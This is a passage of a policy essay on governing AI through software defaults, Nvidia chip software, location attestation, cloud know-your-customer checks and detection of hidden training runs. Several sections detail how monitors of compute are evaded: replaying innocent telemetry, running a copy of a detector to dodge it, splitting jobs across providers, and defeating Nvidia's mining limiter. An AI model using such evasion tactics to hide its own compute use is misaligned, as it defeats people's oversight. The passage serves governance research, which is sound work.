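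A setting with a reassuring name can make users careless. Digregorio and colleagues showed short loading scripts to 53 people who had shared or loaded models, and asked how comfortable they would feel running each one, on a scale from 1 to 10. For PyTorch, turning on the weights-only setting raised the average from 5.9 to 7.0, and the number who worried about hidden code fell from 28 to 13. The researchers had told participants that the model's code would have to come separately. For Keras, a library closely tied to TensorFlow, a setting named safe_mode raised the average from 4.5 to 7.8. The sample was small and recruited through social media and personal contacts, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the shift for Keras was large.

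Keras did not warrant that much trust, because the researchers found several ways around its safe_mode setting. In one, Keras silently ignored the setting if the file was in an older format. Google's security team declined to treat safe_mode as a real security barrier and told the researchers that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code". Keras's maintainers nevertheless fixed the problem with the older format.

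Developers leave much of the responsibility for security to the framework. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, took 16,977 Hugging Face models flagged in a security database and searched public code on GitHub for their names. They found that 3,757 of the models (22.1%) were each mentioned in at least one project. They then studied code from 817 projects closely and found no sign that anyone had verified where a model came from. Developers either overrode the security settings or relied on the framework's defaults.

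A flagged model is not necessarily malicious, and a name in a program does not prove that anyone runs it. Still, the finding helps explain why the default matters so much. A developer who never thinks about torch.load was exposed under the old default but is protected after upgrading to version 2.6 or later. None of these studies measured how many calls to torch.load now use the safe loader, so the overall benefit of the switch is unknown.

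### What users will accept

Maintainers cannot impose whatever default they like, because anyone may copy an open-source project and develop a separate version, called a fork. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell observe that an open project needs broad agreement among its users and contributors, and that unpopular changes are very hard to push through. Their example is React, Facebook's free library for building web pages, whose license the company tried and failed to change. Even a large company that funds and runs a project may therefore have to give way, though one example doesn't show how often this happens.

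PyTorch's switch to a safe loader by default inconvenienced many people but has lasted, probably for two reasons. The users who put up with the errors are also the ones the loader protects, and the new default is easy to override. A team with old files can change one setting, which takes far less effort than maintaining its own version of PyTorch.

A restriction that users could not turn off would meet more resistance. Suppose PyTorch's maintainers tried to prevent dangerous training runs by releasing a version that would not train models above a certain size until the user registered with a regulator. Users could stay on the previous version or delete the check. Someone would probably publish a fork without it, and many law-abiding people would use the fork because they valued their privacy or worked on computers with no internet connection.

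A fork needs regular updates to stay convenient to use, because new chips and new types of model keep appearing. But a fork that differs from the original only by one missing check could copy almost everything else from each official release. The original's maintainers would lose some of their users and could no longer improve those users' other defaults.

### Protecting users and restraining them

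The safe loader works because the user and the maintainers want the same thing. Someone who downloads a model doesn't want it to steal passwords, and has no reason to remove the protection except convenience. An attacker can't change the setting on the victim's computer, so they have to find a flaw or persuade the victim to turn the protection off. Accidents involve no attacker who could adapt to the protection. Defaults are therefore well suited to preventing both third-party attacks and accidents, even though the user has a complete copy of the software.

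Defaults are less effective when the user is the source of the danger. The open code for Stable Diffusion, an image generator first released in 2022, included a filter that blocked sexual images. The filter helped people who wanted to avoid such images, whether for themselves or in a product for the public, but anyone who wanted the images controlled the software and could switch the filter off.

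More careful engineering would not solve this problem. If PyTorch's maintainers fix a flaw in the safe loader, their users will want the fix. But the users a restraining filter is meant to stop have no reason to install a version that is harder to remove. The same is true of any framework safeguard meant to stop users from training a harmful model, since they can edit the framework.

Because most people are lazy, a filter that takes an hour to remove may still stop someone who is merely curious, even if it wouldn't stop a determined person. Some evidence suggests that small obstacles matter. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell attribute the move from TensorFlow to PyTorch to minor differences in ease of use, and suspect that convenience also affects which problems researchers study. A PyTorch user can usually solve a technical problem with one web search, while people who work on automated planning,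 another branch of AI, have to configure their main tool by hand and often can't find answers to their questions. If small obstacles influence what professional researchers do, they probably deter some casual misuse too.

However, those researchers were choosing between tools that both did roughly what they wanted. Someone who wants something the default forbids has a stronger reason to work around it. Some of the developers Siddiq and colleagues studied were willing to edit files and alter libraries just to avoid turning on a setting they distrusted, though they were probably more skilled than most people who might misuse an image generator.

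The friction a default creates also tends to weaken over time, because only one person has to remove the default. Once someone publishes a copy of a model without its filter, everyone else can download that copy. This can easily happen without bad intentions. A few maintainers of the flair library turned off the safe loader, and their choice now applies to everyone who loads a model through the library. How well a restrictive default deters casual users therefore depends more on how easily they can find a copy without it than on how hard it is to remove.

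The remaining effect reduces some harms more than others. If many casual users each do a small share of the damage, for example by making degrading pictures of a classmate, a default that stops a third of them prevents about a third of the damage. A default does less to prevent someone from using a model to design a weapon, because the people who give up after an hour were probably never the main danger.

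## Compilers, drivers and chip software

PyTorch users can delete a restriction from its code, but removing one from Nvidia's software would be harder because the main CUDA libraries and much of the driver come only in compiled form. Every program run on an Nvidia chip needs the driver, and recent data-center chips check that Nvidia has signed their firmware, the low-level software stored on the device. Outsiders would struggle to maintain a rival driver, since each new generation of chips needs a new one.

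Nvidia could therefore make a restriction last longer than PyTorch's maintainers could. That would help safety only if software this far down the stack can detect a dangerous job.

### One matrix multiplication

Training or running a modern model consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a PyTorch program multiplies two matrices that each have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns of 16-bit numbers. Each entry in the result takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, so the whole job takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 137 billion. An H100 running near its peak speed finishes in about a seventh of a millisecond.

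The compiler runs first. It receives a description of the model's operations, including the size and number format of each array, and may merge the multiplication with the next step to save time. It then either generates its own code for the multiplication or calls cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for this kind of arithmetic. Of the three pieces of software, the compiler has the most information about the model's structure, such as the number of layers and how they connect.

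cuBLAS receives the two matrices' dimensions, number format and location in memory. It contains many versions of the multiplication routine, which suit different chips and matrix shapes, and it picks one that should be fast. The driver loads that routine onto the chip and puts it in a queue. At this level, software can record how much memory the program uses and when each routine starts and stops. The chip keeps its own counts too. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power use and traffic with other chips.

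None of these measurements shows what the multiplication is for. Each row of the first matrix might represent a fragment of a word in a chatbot or an amino acid in a protein model. In both cases, cuBLAS receives two blocks of 16-bit numbers and may select the same routine. The software could in principle copy the numbers, but they have no labels showing what they represent.

A log of many operations would give more clues about a model's purpose. A chatbot's last matrix multiplication usually produces a score for each of tens of thousands of word fragments, while a protein model may need scores for only about 20 amino acids. But a developer could hide that difference with little extra computation by padding the smaller matrix with zeros. Even a perfect log would not show whether a team was designing a vaccine or a toxin.

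### The mining limiter

Nvidia once tried to make its software recognize and slow down one use of its chips, cryptocurrency mining. In early 2021, miners were buying graphics cards that gamers wanted. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the driver for the new RTX 3060 card would detect the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut its speed by about half. Nvidia also had a commercial motive, because it was launching a separate line of chips for miners. That spring, it extended the limiter to newly made cards of three other models, which it labeled "Lite Hash Rate" (Wuebbling, *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*). Cards that people had already bought kept their full speed.

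Ethereum mining was unusually easy to target. Miners competed to find a number that gave a suitable result when put through a fixed formula. The network rejected answers from any other formula, so every miner had to run the same calculation, which read from a table of several gigabytes in a distinctive pattern. Gamers had no reason to run it, so the limiter could slow it without affecting them. Miners also couldn't easily switch to mining another currency. In a statement reproduced in techyes' *Nvidia will not reduce 3060 ti 3070 3080 3090 eth mining*, Nvidia said that the limiter also covered similar algorithms and that other currencies added little to demand for its chips.

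At the launch, AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* predicted that detecting mining would be easy but enforcing the limit would be hard, because miners would need to defeat only one driver to remove it from every card. Nvidia replied that a "secure handshake" between the driver, chip and firmware protected the limiter, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*.

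Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally disabled the limiter in some configurations. Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reports that a driver for developers, published in mid-March, included internal code that removed the limit. A later driver restored the limit, but people who had the faulty driver could keep using it. Over the following months, independent programmers recovered part of the lost speed on other cards, and by May 2022 mining software could run most of the limited cards at full speed. The limiter had slowed at least some mining for about 15 months. Ethereum stopped using mining that September.

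AI training would be much harder to target than mining. A developer can change the order of the operations, their sizes or the number format and still get a useful model, and there is no network to reject the result. Chatbots, weather models and medical software use the same operations, so a limiter would also slow many legitimate users' work. The slowdown might also deter AI developers less than miners. A miner may not buy a card that earns half as much, but a well-funded laboratory can use twice as many chips or wait twice as long.

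Still, the limiter is an imperfect guide to what a chip maker could achieve. It ran on consumer cards in their owners' homes. Nvidia's current data-center chips have stronger protections, including a built-in secret key that lets a remote server verify the chip's configuration. Cloud firms use these protections to keep customers' data apart. Ansari notes that the protections were not meant to withstand an owner who physically attacks the chip.

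### CUDA's license and its rivals

Nvidia also has legal control over its software. Nvidia's *EULA* (2025), the license for CUDA and the driver, lets developers write applications only for systems with Nvidia chips. It forbids them to reverse engineer the output of Nvidia's tools to translate it for another company's hardware. Nvidia can end the license if it decides to stop providing the software in a country, and users there must then destroy their copies.

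These terms mainly protect Nvidia's business and help it comply with export law. The license mentions systems whose failure could kill people, such as medical and military equipment, only to warn that Nvidia has not tested the software for them and accepts no liability. Users must provide information that Nvidia reasonably requests to verify compliance, but if they refuse or lie, Nvidia's remedy is a lawsuit.

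Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* found the translation clause in the files installed with CUDA 11.6 and later. The clause appears to target ZLUDA, which lets other companies' chips run compiled CUDA programs, and some Chinese chip makers. It covers compiled output, so developers still seem free to recompile their own source code for other chips.

Open tools make that fairly easy for many PyTorch users, most of whom never write CUDA code. PyTorch's compiler can generate code in Triton, an open-source language from OpenAI that works on both Nvidia and AMD chips. AMD's ROCm platform, which is mostly open source, provides its own versions of the main CUDA libraries, and PyTorch supports it officially. XLA, the compiler that JAX uses, can target Google's TPU chips. PyTorch users can reach TPUs through an add-on, and Google has been working on fuller support.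 TechPowerUp (2024) also lists Intel's oneAPI among the rivals.

The largest developers can already do without CUDA, as Google does when it trains Gemini on TPUs. Moving away from CUDA would be harder for a small team, especially one that depends on code tuned only for Nvidia chips.

Open compilers replace only part of Nvidia's software. On an Nvidia chip, Triton can replace cuBLAS, but Nvidia's closed tools still turn Triton's output into machine instructions, and Nvidia's driver still runs them. Users could therefore avoid a restriction in cuBLAS without buying anything. To avoid a restriction in the driver or firmware, they would have to break it, as the miners did, or switch to another company's chips.

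### Checking where chips are

Chip software is better suited to locating chips, which matters to governments that restrict their export. In December 2025, Nvidia announced an optional monitoring service for data centers, now called Fleet Intelligence, and said its chips contained no kill switches or tracking hardware. The customer installs a small program that sends Nvidia readings such as power use, temperature and errors. The program cannot change how the chips run, and Nvidia says it collects only data about the machines. On the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the service also offers attestation, in which the chip signs a report on its own firmware and Nvidia's server checks it.

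The service can estimate a chip's location from the time its messages take to reach Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, reports that this is about as accurate as locating a computer by its internet address. The method works because no signal travels faster than light. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen needs at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. If the answer arrives in 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 750 kilometers of the server. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot speed it up. To make the chip look closer, the smuggler would have to extract its secret key and use it on a machine nearer the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

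Chip makers have given conflicting accounts of whether such checks are practical. In March 2026 the US Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the requirements, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though not in writing, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to an interview summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

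On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced a broader compliance program. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will require non-US "neoclouds", firms that specialize in renting out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence. The service covers more than 100,000 chips, a small part of the millions that Nvidia has sold, and its records feed into audits by the US Commerce Department. Cloud firms in Southeast Asia must reportedly join a monitoring program to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

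The monitoring program is open source, so a cloud firm could read, alter or remove it. Firms will probably comply anyway because they want Nvidia to keep selling them chips, so this arrangement depends little on closed code.

A smuggler who already has the chips has no such reason. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a US Justice Department case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Both are from the older Hopper generation, which Fleet Intelligence can monitor but not attest. A chip that stops reporting may still be a useful clue if someone has a record of where it should be.

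*Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concludes that location checks would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but have "significant shortcomings" that policymakers have neglected. It recommends that a trusted third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest, and that inspectors follow up on suspicious results.

### Which mechanisms are ready

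Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed proposals for governing AI through hardware and sorted 20 mechanisms into groups by how close they are to use. Some appear in more than one group because a simple version is ready before a secure one.

| Readiness | Main mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud firms' usage records; identifying AI workloads when customers cooperate; rough power monitoring; trade data; physical inspections; refusing cloud customers; export controls; reporting of large training runs |
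| Near-term | Location checks by software; chip registries; identity checks on cloud customers; attestation using existing commercial features |
| Needs research | Secure counters for computation; proof of how a developer trained a model; off-switches; remote disabling |
| Speculative | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties; limits on networking built into chips |

Nearly everything in the first group is administrative, and none of it requires Nvidia to add restrictions to its code. The closest thing to a technical detector is software that identifies AI workloads from signs such as power use and network traffic. One such system recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Researchers have not systematically tested these systems against people who disguise their work, and recognizing training is much easier than recognizing its purpose.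 Power readings alone are not enough to distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

Nvidia built the H100's existing counters for debugging. Of the options for measuring computation, Ansari considers them the weakest against an adversary because software can reach them through the firmware. A secure version would take an estimated 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough.

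Imperfect protection can still be useful. Ansari argues that it can deter companies and criminal groups as long as evasion costs more than compliance. A government could probably break into a few chips in a laboratory, but doing the same to thousands would be impractical, and inspectors might find traces of the tampering.

### Stronger safety or a push toward rivals

Restrictions built into chips could cover activity that no lab or cloud firm oversees, such as someone running a downloaded model on their own servers. Gomes favors chip-level safeguards for this reason. They might let developers publish weights widely while the hardware limits how people use them.

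But Gomes also warns that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative moves activity to places with less oversight. Ansari cites a similar result from a game-theoretic model of export controls, in which very strict controls speed up a rival country's own innovation and lax ones allow persistent evasion. Remote off-switches would meet particular resistance because they would give the few countries that dominate chip production power over everyone else's infrastructure.

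How strongly users react probably depends on how much the restriction burdens them. A location check requires a cloud firm to run a small program and give up some privacy, and the firm would hardly rewrite all its software to avoid that. A driver that could slow or refuse jobs would worry every customer, because it could not reliably distinguish dangerous work from ordinary work. Even a national laboratory with nothing to hide might pay to switch away from Nvidia to remove that risk, and Nvidia would then also lose the location data from that laboratory.

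Switching to AMD or Google would not help a customer escape a rule that applied to all American chip makers. The main alternative would be Chinese chips, which still provide only a small share of the world's AI computing power, so for now the United States has considerable room to impose conditions on sales. But a secure on-chip restriction could take up to eight years to become widespread, which would give Chinese companies time to improve their chips and software.

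## What cloud providers can see and refuse

Secure controls inside chips may be years away, but cloud firms can already keep usage records and refuse customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should use compute providers as intermediaries in regulating AI. Airlines already play a similar role in aviation security by verifying passengers' identities, keeping records and refusing to let some people board. The proposal covers only customers who use enough computing power to build or run the most advanced models, so it would not affect most of a cloud firm's customers.

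### Securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers

Heim and colleagues assign compute providers four roles. The first is to secure AI systems by protecting model weights, training data and algorithms from theft. Providers already spend heavily on security because their customers demand it, and one provider's defenses can protect several AI companies at once. Like PyTorch's safe loader, these defenses work partly because customers want them, but they can't make up for an AI company's own careless security.

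The other roles may bring the provider into conflict with its customer. As a record keeper, the provider stores basic information about who used how much computing power. Governments could use totals from these records to follow the growth of AI, and after an incident investigators could use the records to trace a system to the people who ran it. The provider might release a customer's records only in response to a warrant or similar demand, or a law might require it to report very large jobs automatically.

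A cloud provider acting as a verifier checks who the customer is, what kind of job is running and how much computation it has used. A provider acting as an enforcer limits or cuts off access when a customer breaks the rules. For example, it might refuse to run a model that lacks a required license, or it might shut down an AI system that is spreading like a computer worm.

Egan and Heim had worked out the identity checks in more detail in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). At the time, US export controls kept the most advanced chips out of China, but Chinese companies could still use those chips through the cloud. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on this access, partly because it might push Chinese customers toward their own country's technology. They preferred providing cloud access to exporting chips because a provider can limit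 or end a customer's access at any time, while nobody can recall an exported chip.

Under their scheme, once a customer's total computation passed a threshold, the provider would verify the customer's identity, look for fraud, keep records and report customers who matched high-risk profiles set by the government. The Commerce Department would need staff who understood the technology and would have to revise the threshold as training became more efficient. Other countries would eventually have to adopt similar rules. An identity check could also stop an AI system from renting computers for itself, because every large account would need a legal entity behind it.

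A respected AI lab would pass an identity check even if it were training a very dangerous model. To notice that model, a provider has to examine the computing job as well as the customer.

### What the provider already knows

Cloud providers get much of the useful information from ordinary billing and maintenance. Heim and colleagues think this information is probably enough to recognize a large training run and estimate its size. More detailed checks, such as finding out what data a model was trained on, currently require direct access to the customer's code and data.

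| Question | Evidence | Must the provider inspect code or data? |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Identity documents, payment details, email and internet addresses | No |
| How much computing power did it use? | Number and type of chips, hours of use | No |
| Is it training a model or running one? | Network traffic, power use, chip activity | Usually not, unless the customer disguises the job |
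| What did the model learn from? | Training data | Yes |
| Did the developer run a required safety test? | Test code and results | Yes |
| What harmful things can the model do? | Tests of the model itself | Yes |

The provider can answer the first two questions with high confidence if the customer is honest about its identity. The last question matters most for safety, but usage records contain almost no information about it. A regulator can still use the records to identify the few companies to ask.

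### A training run of 10²⁶ operations

A US executive order from October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the figure is still a useful example of a threshold for very large models.

Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. This is about 40% of an H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers, which allows for time that chips spend waiting for data or for each other. The calculation is then:

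10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

A developer could finish the job with 29,000 chips in 100 days. At Epoch AI's price of $25,000 per H100, buying them would cost more than $700 million, excluding buildings and electricity. Renting them at an illustrative $2 per chip per hour would cost about $140 million. A cloud firm would be unlikely to overlook a customer that large, and if it refused, few other firms could supply the chips.

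The provider can't calculate the exact number of operations from the bill, because it may not know how efficiently the customer uses the chips. An H100 can also perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. If a customer somehow ran 8-bit training at the chip's peak speed, it could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 585,000 chip-days, a fifth of the earlier figure. A cautious regulator might therefore ask providers to report customers well before their estimated total reaches the legal threshold. Providers would then report more harmless customers, but still only those who rent thousands of chips for months.

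### Telling training from other work

A cloud provider cannot tell from a large bill alone whether a customer is training a model, because running a popular chatbot may also take thousands of chips. To distinguish the two, providers can look for differences in network traffic and for clues in the chips' physical behavior.

Running a finished model, called inference, requires only processing the text. Training also requires calculating how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the processing. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same model and amount of text.

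Rahman and Tajdari trained a program to recognize AI training from nine basic readings that Nvidia's software provides, including power use, temperature and memory use. The readings don't include the customer's code, weights or data. The researchers recorded them once per second in 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. The program was 98.2% accurate overall and wrongly labeled about 3% of other work as training.

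A 3% error rate could produce many false alarms if training is rare. Suppose 20 of a provider's 1,000 customers are training models, and the reported error rates apply to whole customers. The program would correctly flag about 20 customers and wrongly flag about 30. The false alarms would be a serious problem if the provider cut off every flagged customer, but a small one if it only asked the few with thousands of chips to explain their work.

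Rahman and Tajdari also tested the detector on disguised training jobs. Over five rounds, they alternated between inventing new disguises and retraining the detector. Their 20 families of disguises included slowing the chips down, imitating cryptocurrency mining and mixing training with inference. Some of the early disguises fooled the original detector most of the time. After retraining, it caught every disguise it had seen and usually caught new ones.

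The most successful evaders could study the detector's internal workings. In one test, they ran a copy of it alongside the training job and switched to other work whenever the copy began to flag the job. Such tactics evaded the detector up to 94% of the time. After training on similar attacks, the detector caught 43% to 87% of the attacks left out of its training. A cloud firm could make these attacks harder by keeping its detector secret.

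Jobs that used several chips were easier to detect, with detection rates of at least 99.6%, because the chips have to exchange information in recognizable patterns. This is encouraging because large models require many chips, but the largest experiments used only eight, far fewer than 29,000.

Measuring a whole building's power use might help detect training on larger clusters. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centers that found about 21% spare power capacity during inference but only 3% during training. Chips in a training job tend to reach their peak power at the same time. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) proposes tracking the resulting rhythm in a data center's total power use, even when smaller jobs run in the background. Its tests used simulated data, so the method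 has not yet been tested on the irregular power use of a real building.

### Splitting the job

A customer could try to stay under a reporting threshold by splitting the work among several cloud firms. If four firms each supplied about 7,200 chips for 100 days, none would see more than a quarter of the 10²⁶ operations. In 2024, Heim and colleagues considered this difficult because training a large model required chips in the same place. Chips exchange large amounts of data during training, and links between distant data centers are slower than the wiring inside one.

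The developer could avoid that problem by using one provider at a time. It could rent 29,000 chips from the first firm for 25 days, save a checkpoint, and continue with the second. Each firm would again see a quarter of the computation, but it would also see a very large cluster. A rule based on the number of chips could therefore catch this tactic even if a rule based on total operations missed it.

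Cloud providers could catch both tactics if they combined their records. Egan and Heim recommend that providers cooperate for this reason, and ask the government to explain what competition law lets them share. Providers would still need to know that four accounts in different names belonged to the same developer, and checking only the name on each account would do little to reveal this if the developer had set up four companies.

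An older proposal would make splitting a job useless by inspecting the chips. In Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), firmware occasionally saves a snapshot of what a chip is training, and inspectors later check a random sample of chips. If each chip saves one snapshot per day on average, a job of 2.9 million chip-days produces about 2.9 million snapshots, whether it uses 29,000 chips for 100 days or 290,000 chips for 10. Shavit proves that spreading the job over more chips cannot lower the chance that inspectors find a snapshot from it. The proof assumes inspectors can sample from all the chips, and the snapshots are much more intrusive than a usage record.

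### Owning the hardware

Some leading developers, such as Google and Meta, train models on their own chips instead of renting from an independent firm. Heim and colleagues want any rules to cover a company's internal use too, so that it can't avoid them by claiming to have no customers. But the company would then be reporting on itself, with no outside provider to check it.

Software readings are not much help when the party being monitored owns the machines. A cloud customer usually can't alter the provider's monitoring system, but an owner can replace it. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the owner could record the readings from an innocent job and replay them while secretly training a model. On such machines, Rahman and Tajdari's detector would need chips that protect and sign their own readings, and a way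 to prove that nobody had replaced the monitoring software.

Gargiulo and Kulp measured the power use of a single Nvidia H200 from outside, by clamping a probe around its power cables and taking about 10 million readings per second. Using five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, their detector told training, inference and non-AI computing apart with 97% accuracy. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power when the chip updated the model's parameters, which happens because that step depends mostly on memory speed.

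They also tested four ways of disguising training as inference, which reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. With the same slowdowns, the 100-day job above would take 139 to 326 days. They tested each disguise against a detector trained on the other three, which caught at least 99% of attempts for three of the four disguises. The fourth updates only a small set of added parameters and hides those updates among long stretches of inference. The detector caught 48% to 88% of these attempts, and adding a rule that looked for the brief fall in power raised this to at least 98%.

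This method doesn't rely on the owner's honesty, but an inspector needs access to the building and would probably have to keep equipment there. A government could arrange that in its own country, or through a treaty. An ordinary cloud firm has no right to put probes in a competitor's data center. The detector has been shown to work on only one chip, so nobody knows yet how well it would work elsewhere.

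### Capability gained after training

Rules based on large training runs assume that dangerous abilities come mainly from training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue in *Position* that this assumption is becoming less reliable. A user can make an existing model more capable by giving it better tools, access to restricted data or more computation while it works on a problem, or by having several copies work together.

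They call the improvement from extra computation "inference gain". A model might write a much longer chain of reasoning, or try a problem many times and combine its answers. With one such technique, a small model in Alibaba's Qwen family matched larger reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

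This would be hard to notice, as a rough calculation shows. Generating one token takes about two operations for each parameter the model uses, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters would need about 2 × 10²⁰ operations to produce a billion tokens, enough text to fill several thousand books. At the useful speed assumed earlier, that takes less than six chip-days. Inference is often less efficient than training, but even at a tenth of that speed the job would take only 58 chip-days. Nine chips could finish it in a week, and thousands of companies rent that many.

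Goemans and colleagues consider three ways for cloud firms to respond: identity checks, automated inspection of what customers do with the models, and monitoring for unusual amounts of inference. They doubt that any one is enough by itself. For example, a search for software flaws might need an unusual amount of computation today but a normal amount in a few years. They see more promise in combining the signals. A provider might look at a customer's logs only if a filter found signs of dangerous content, computation rose sharply and the customer had no legitimate reason for the work.

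The amount of compute used in training still matters, because extra inference works better with a stronger model. Goemans and colleagues accept this objection but reply that rising capabilities in widely available models let more people do dangerous things, even if the best model remains well ahead. Cloud records can help governments follow the development of the strongest models but are much less useful for finding a small group that misuses an existing one.

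### US rules from 2024 to 2026

For years, US export law treated renting out a chip very differently from shipping it abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls at the Commerce Department, decided in 2009 that selling cloud computing was not an export and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

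In January 2024, BIS proposed that US cloud firms verify the identity of foreign customers and report some of those customers' training runs. The reports would have covered large models that could help with malicious cyber activity, and would have included the customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses (Lu 2025, *Compute Monitoring*). The proposal did not make clear how to determine whether a model had such abilities. It was based partly on the executive order that Trump later revoked and partly on an order from his first term.

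A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which revised the controls on advanced chips and added controls on the weights of some advanced models that developers had not made public. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system with different terms for different groups of countries. The new administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026.

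Identity checks survived in a narrower form. In January, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) set conditions for selling certain chips to China, including that the recipient use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorized people from using the chips remotely.

The largest change for cloud firms took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to an overseas data center if the supplier knows the center will provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. A data center that already has the chips also needs a license if it starts serving such customers above the threshold. Those that were already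 doing so have until February 17, 2027, to get one.

### Twelve million units of processing performance

The November rule defines significant computing power as a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. To calculate a chip's TPP, regulators multiply its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. It would take about 760 H100s or about 330 B200s to reach the threshold.

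These are fairly small clusters for training a language model. At Epoch AI's price, 760 H100s would cost about $19 million. At the useful speed assumed earlier, they could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days and would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. But the November rule is based on the capacity available to customers rather than the operations they have performed, so a provider can apply it before a job begins, without estimating how efficiently the customer will use the chips.

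Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones that can share work as a unit. A customer can't avoid it by renting 500 H100s in each of two linked data centers. Renting them from two unrelated firms might work, since neither firm would necessarily know about the other rental. The law firm advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how capacity is added up.

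The seller of the chips must ask whom the data center will serve and how much capacity those customers will get. The operator of the data center must find out who owns each customer, directly or indirectly. A start-up in Singapore counts as Chinese under the rule if its ultimate parent company is in Shenzhen. A firm can't avoid responsibility by not asking, because US export law treats awareness of a high probability that something is true as knowledge of it.

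In most cases, neither of them has to find out what the customer is training. The exception is "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. These do not need a license, so someone has to establish that a customer's system is one. None of the detectors described above does this. An operator would probably have to rely on the customer's contracts and description of its business, or look at the job itself.

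### An export control, and what it says about safety rules

The November rule is meant to stop foreign companies from getting around US limits on chip shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the Trump administration's name for AI. The rule therefore covers a Chinese company that wants to train a harmless weather model, but not an American company that trains a model that could design weapons. No company can satisfy the rule by testing its model or improving its safeguards, although BIS will consider license applications case by case.

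Still, a safety rule for large training runs could use much of the same process. The US government has decided that data centers can count the chips available to a group of customers, trace the owners of those customers and ask permission before serving them. A safety rule could set a much higher threshold, which would reduce the number of customers to check. The cluster in the earlier example was about 38 times the November threshold.

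The rule also gives the United States a way to influence data centers in other countries. An operator in Malaysia may have no American customers or offices, but it needs American chips and may have trouble buying more if it ignores the 90-day deadline. BIS has threatened further export controls and import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. A government could attach safety conditions to chip sales in the same way, though that would give other countries another reason to look for suppliers elsewhere.

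So far, the rule shows only that a government is willing to require these checks. It has been in force for about two weeks, which is too short to know how many customers will hide their ownership or how often BIS will catch them. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier cloud deals could be challenged.

The November rule depends on who owns the customer, which a cloud firm can often learn from documents. A rule against training dangerous models would face a further difficulty, because it would depend partly on what the finished model can do, and ownership documents don't show that. Lawmakers could avoid the problem by requiring every developer above a certain size to register and test its models, whatever their purpose. The cloud firm would then only have to check that the developer had registered.

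### Customers' privacy and the US Constitution

Cloud customers include hospitals, banks and companies that compete with the cloud provider, so many would object to having their work inspected. Lu argues in a law journal that a US law forcing providers to read customers' data might be unconstitutional.

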